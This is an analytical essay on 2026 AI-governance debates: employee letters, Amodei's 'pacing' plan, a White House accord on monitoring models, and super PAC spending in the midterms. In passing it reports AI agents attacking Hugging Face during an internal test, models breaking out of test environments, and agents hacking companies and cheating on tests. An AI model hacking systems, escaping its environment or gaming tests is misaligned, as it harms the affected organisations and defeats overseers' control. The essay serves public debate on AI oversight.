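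Signers agreed on little else, judging by the comments they left on the letter's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, preferred that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while one of his colleagues did not favour stopping.

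This is close to Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement, because people with conflicting reasons agreed on one action. But the signers agreed only to prepare, and put off deciding when anyone should use the tools, which is what they disagreed about most.

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the letter clause by clause and welcomed it as progress, but thought it hid the danger. He pointed out that "address emerging risks" could mean fixing models that break out of their test environments or preventing machines from wiping out humanity, and that a reader might take the first meaning while a signer intended the second. He would have asked for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording. He thought it was deliberately vague, and that many people would not have signed if it had included the word "stop".

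### Amodei's plan and the replies

Six weeks later Amodei published an essay that did ask companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. His plan has three steps:

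1. Embedded evaluators. Each company gives a team of outsiders, for example from the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
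3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

He also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Studying them, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research but a weaker answer to the 2023 pause letter, which proposed using the time to write shared safety protocols and have outsiders audit them.

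Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also allow embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

Meta was less enthusiastic. In July, on the day its chief scientist signed the employees' letter, Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In the week before the employees' letter, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft backed another that presented openly shared models as the route to safety. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that Anthropic didn't sign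 that one.

Critics of the industry accepted some of Amodei's account of the problem but rejected the idea that he should prescribe the solution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His main question is whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

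### Four meanings of "pace"

By the autumn, people who wanted very different things were all talking about pace.

| Who | In their own words | What they wanted companies to do now |
|---|---|---|
| The employees | Society "may need the option to buy time" | Nothing yet, because the request was to the government |
| OpenAI, on the employees' letter | At some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" | Help the government and other labs to develop the tools |
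| Amodei | "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress" | Let in evaluators, and take longer to make models safe |
| Campaigners for a ban, October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Stop work on it until there is scientific consensus and public support |

The last quotation is from the Future of Life Institute's statement, as reproduced in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

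Suppose a company finds that its newest model can do most of the work of building the next one. With the tools that the employees wanted, governments could slow every company down, but the signers haven't agreed whether this would be the time to do so. Amodei would keep training while evaluators check the work, and would want rivals to accept the same limits. Musk would let the research continue but delay the product. A campaigner for a ban would want the company to stop if the next model might be superintelligent.

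These differences matter because danger can arise before a model is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that included an unreleased model, so holding back public releases would not have prevented the attack. Evaluators with access to internal tests might have noticed it. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't obviously have applied, since nobody claims those models outperform people at essentially everything.

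Amodei and the campaigners disagree about who should judge whether AI can be built safely, as well as about speed. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The October 2025 statement would leave that judgement to scientists in general and to the public.

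### From the letters to the White House accord

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On 9 September, it called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Some members of Congress also wanted mandatory rules. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, uses the employees' letter to argue for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

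President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back, so the two governments most important to global coordination had both reacted badly.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its terms. Each company undertakes to:

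1. monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways;
2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

None of this is legally binding. The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring didn't work, the board committee would be responsible for fixing it, and no official could require it to do so.

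The accord followed the companies' proposals to slow down, but none of its four commitments limits the pace of development. It is also vaguer than Amodei's plan, in which embedded evaluators would have continuing access like an employee's and would report incidents. The accord's auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended". Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his. That overstates the similarity, though the accord did get Meta and xAI to accept outside checks in principle. The signers also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thought the accord a positive step in many ways and preferred to see it as a path towards self-regulation.

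On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. This makes it harder to agree on terms, because campaigners use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine they want to ban, while the administration now applies almost the same word to products already on sale. An official following the order could read a call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban AI.

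Amodei's November essay is the most detailed position taken by the head of a large AI company after the accord. He outlines a law that would include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In other parts of the essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he didn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. On this issue, Anthropic was therefore closer to the groups that had fought preemption, and to Trahan's revised bill, than to most of the industry.

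In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small part of the international effort the employees had asked for. Amodei welcomed the agreement.

### The money behind the positions

While they were publishing these texts, people from the same companies were paying to elect members of Congress. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that had spent heavily to defeat sceptics. It supports Democrats through one affiliate and Republicans through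 another. A third, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

Public First was the largest group on the other side. Its co-founder Brad Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had asked for changes to the FRONTIER Act. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

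| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money from | Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors | Anthropic, Amodei and other AI safety supporters |
| Wants | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, many in safe seats | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores, author of New York's RAISE Act | $8 million to defeat him | $15 million to support him |

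Bores lost his Democratic primary in June. His loss was Leading the Future's clearest success and a warning to other state lawmakers who write AI laws.

OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules doesn't strictly contradict its president's spending to defeat the author of a state law, if the national rules are meant to replace the state ones. Brockman also spent his own money. Still, anyone negotiating with OpenAI would have reason to ask which national rules it meant. In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million to the network, according to a *New York Times* report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It isn't clear whether he had changed his mind about regulation or about the committee's chances.

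Anthropic's spending matches its public position better, but it has interests too. A law requiring embedded evaluators would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that hadn't started using them.

Both networks became more cautious as the election approached. HR NEWS, citing an analysis by the Intercept, reports that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. The exceptions went badly for Leading the Future. Its Republican affiliate and another committee close to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also reports that Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

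Carson overstated the results when he called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats did well almost everywhere, and several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Voters did dislike AI, and two-thirds told an NBC exit poll that it would do society more harm than good. But many of the winners had campaigned on data centres, and a vote cast in anger over an electricity bill doesn't show what the voter thinks about recursive self-improvement.

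The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's. Both have already negotiated state AI laws with the companies. Public First supported both candidates.

### Should the companies be in the room?

The first argument for involving the companies is that outsiders can't see how much AI research the systems are already doing. The employees' letter was partly a report from people who can. But lawmakers can get information without giving the companies a say over the text of a law. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September by the sponsors of three state laws, relied on published reports of agents hacking real companies and cheating on tests, and called them a warning shot. Disclosure duties and whistleblower protections would produce more such reports.

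Companies also know what is workable. For example, according to Mowshowitz, they let embedded evaluators in but didn't give them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Lawmakers who put "employee-like access" into a statute without consulting the companies might have discovered this problem much later. But Amodei chose that phrase, and his company was among those that then gave evaluators less access than it had offered.

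The strongest argument for including companies is that they can act immediately. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators on the day it proposed them, and OpenAI promised to follow within days. Congress had been debating AI for three years without requiring anything similar. But voluntary adoption depends on companies' willingness, and they can stop when it becomes expensive. Even Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

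One argument against including them is that industry members of the expert group in Brussels got the words "red lines" deleted. A company can also weaken a rule after helping to shape it. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which lets large developers write the safety plans that the state holds them to. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic then wrote one framework for the law and kept another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one. The reason may be innocent, since a company that can be fined for breaking a promise will word it carefully, but the public can enforce only the more cautiously worded document.

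Getting companies to sign a text also seems to weaken it. In 2023 the heads of the leading labs signed a sentence about extinction that committed them to nothing. The 2026 letter went further but had to leave out the word "stop." The accord had the most powerful signatories and did not address pace. The weaker wording may have been worth it for the letter, since Gottheimer could cite it when he asked for mandatory rules. That is harder to say of the other text, because Trump wanted the companies to police themselves, and politicians who oppose a law can now cite the accord.

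Treating staff and companies separately would help. More than 100 current and former employees supported SB 1047 in 2024 while several of their employers fought it, and Zuckerberg attacked the warnings that his chief scientist was signing. Staff can supply technical knowledge without speaking for their company. They aren't neutral, since many own shares. Nearly a quarter of those who signed on the first day did so anonymously, which suggests that some didn't feel free to speak.

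A coalition could therefore agree on its demands with AI company staff, without their employers, and then ask the companies how to make the rules work. Wiener did something like this with SB 1047. He changed the bill to meet some of Anthropic's objections but kept its main duties, and the governor still vetoed it.
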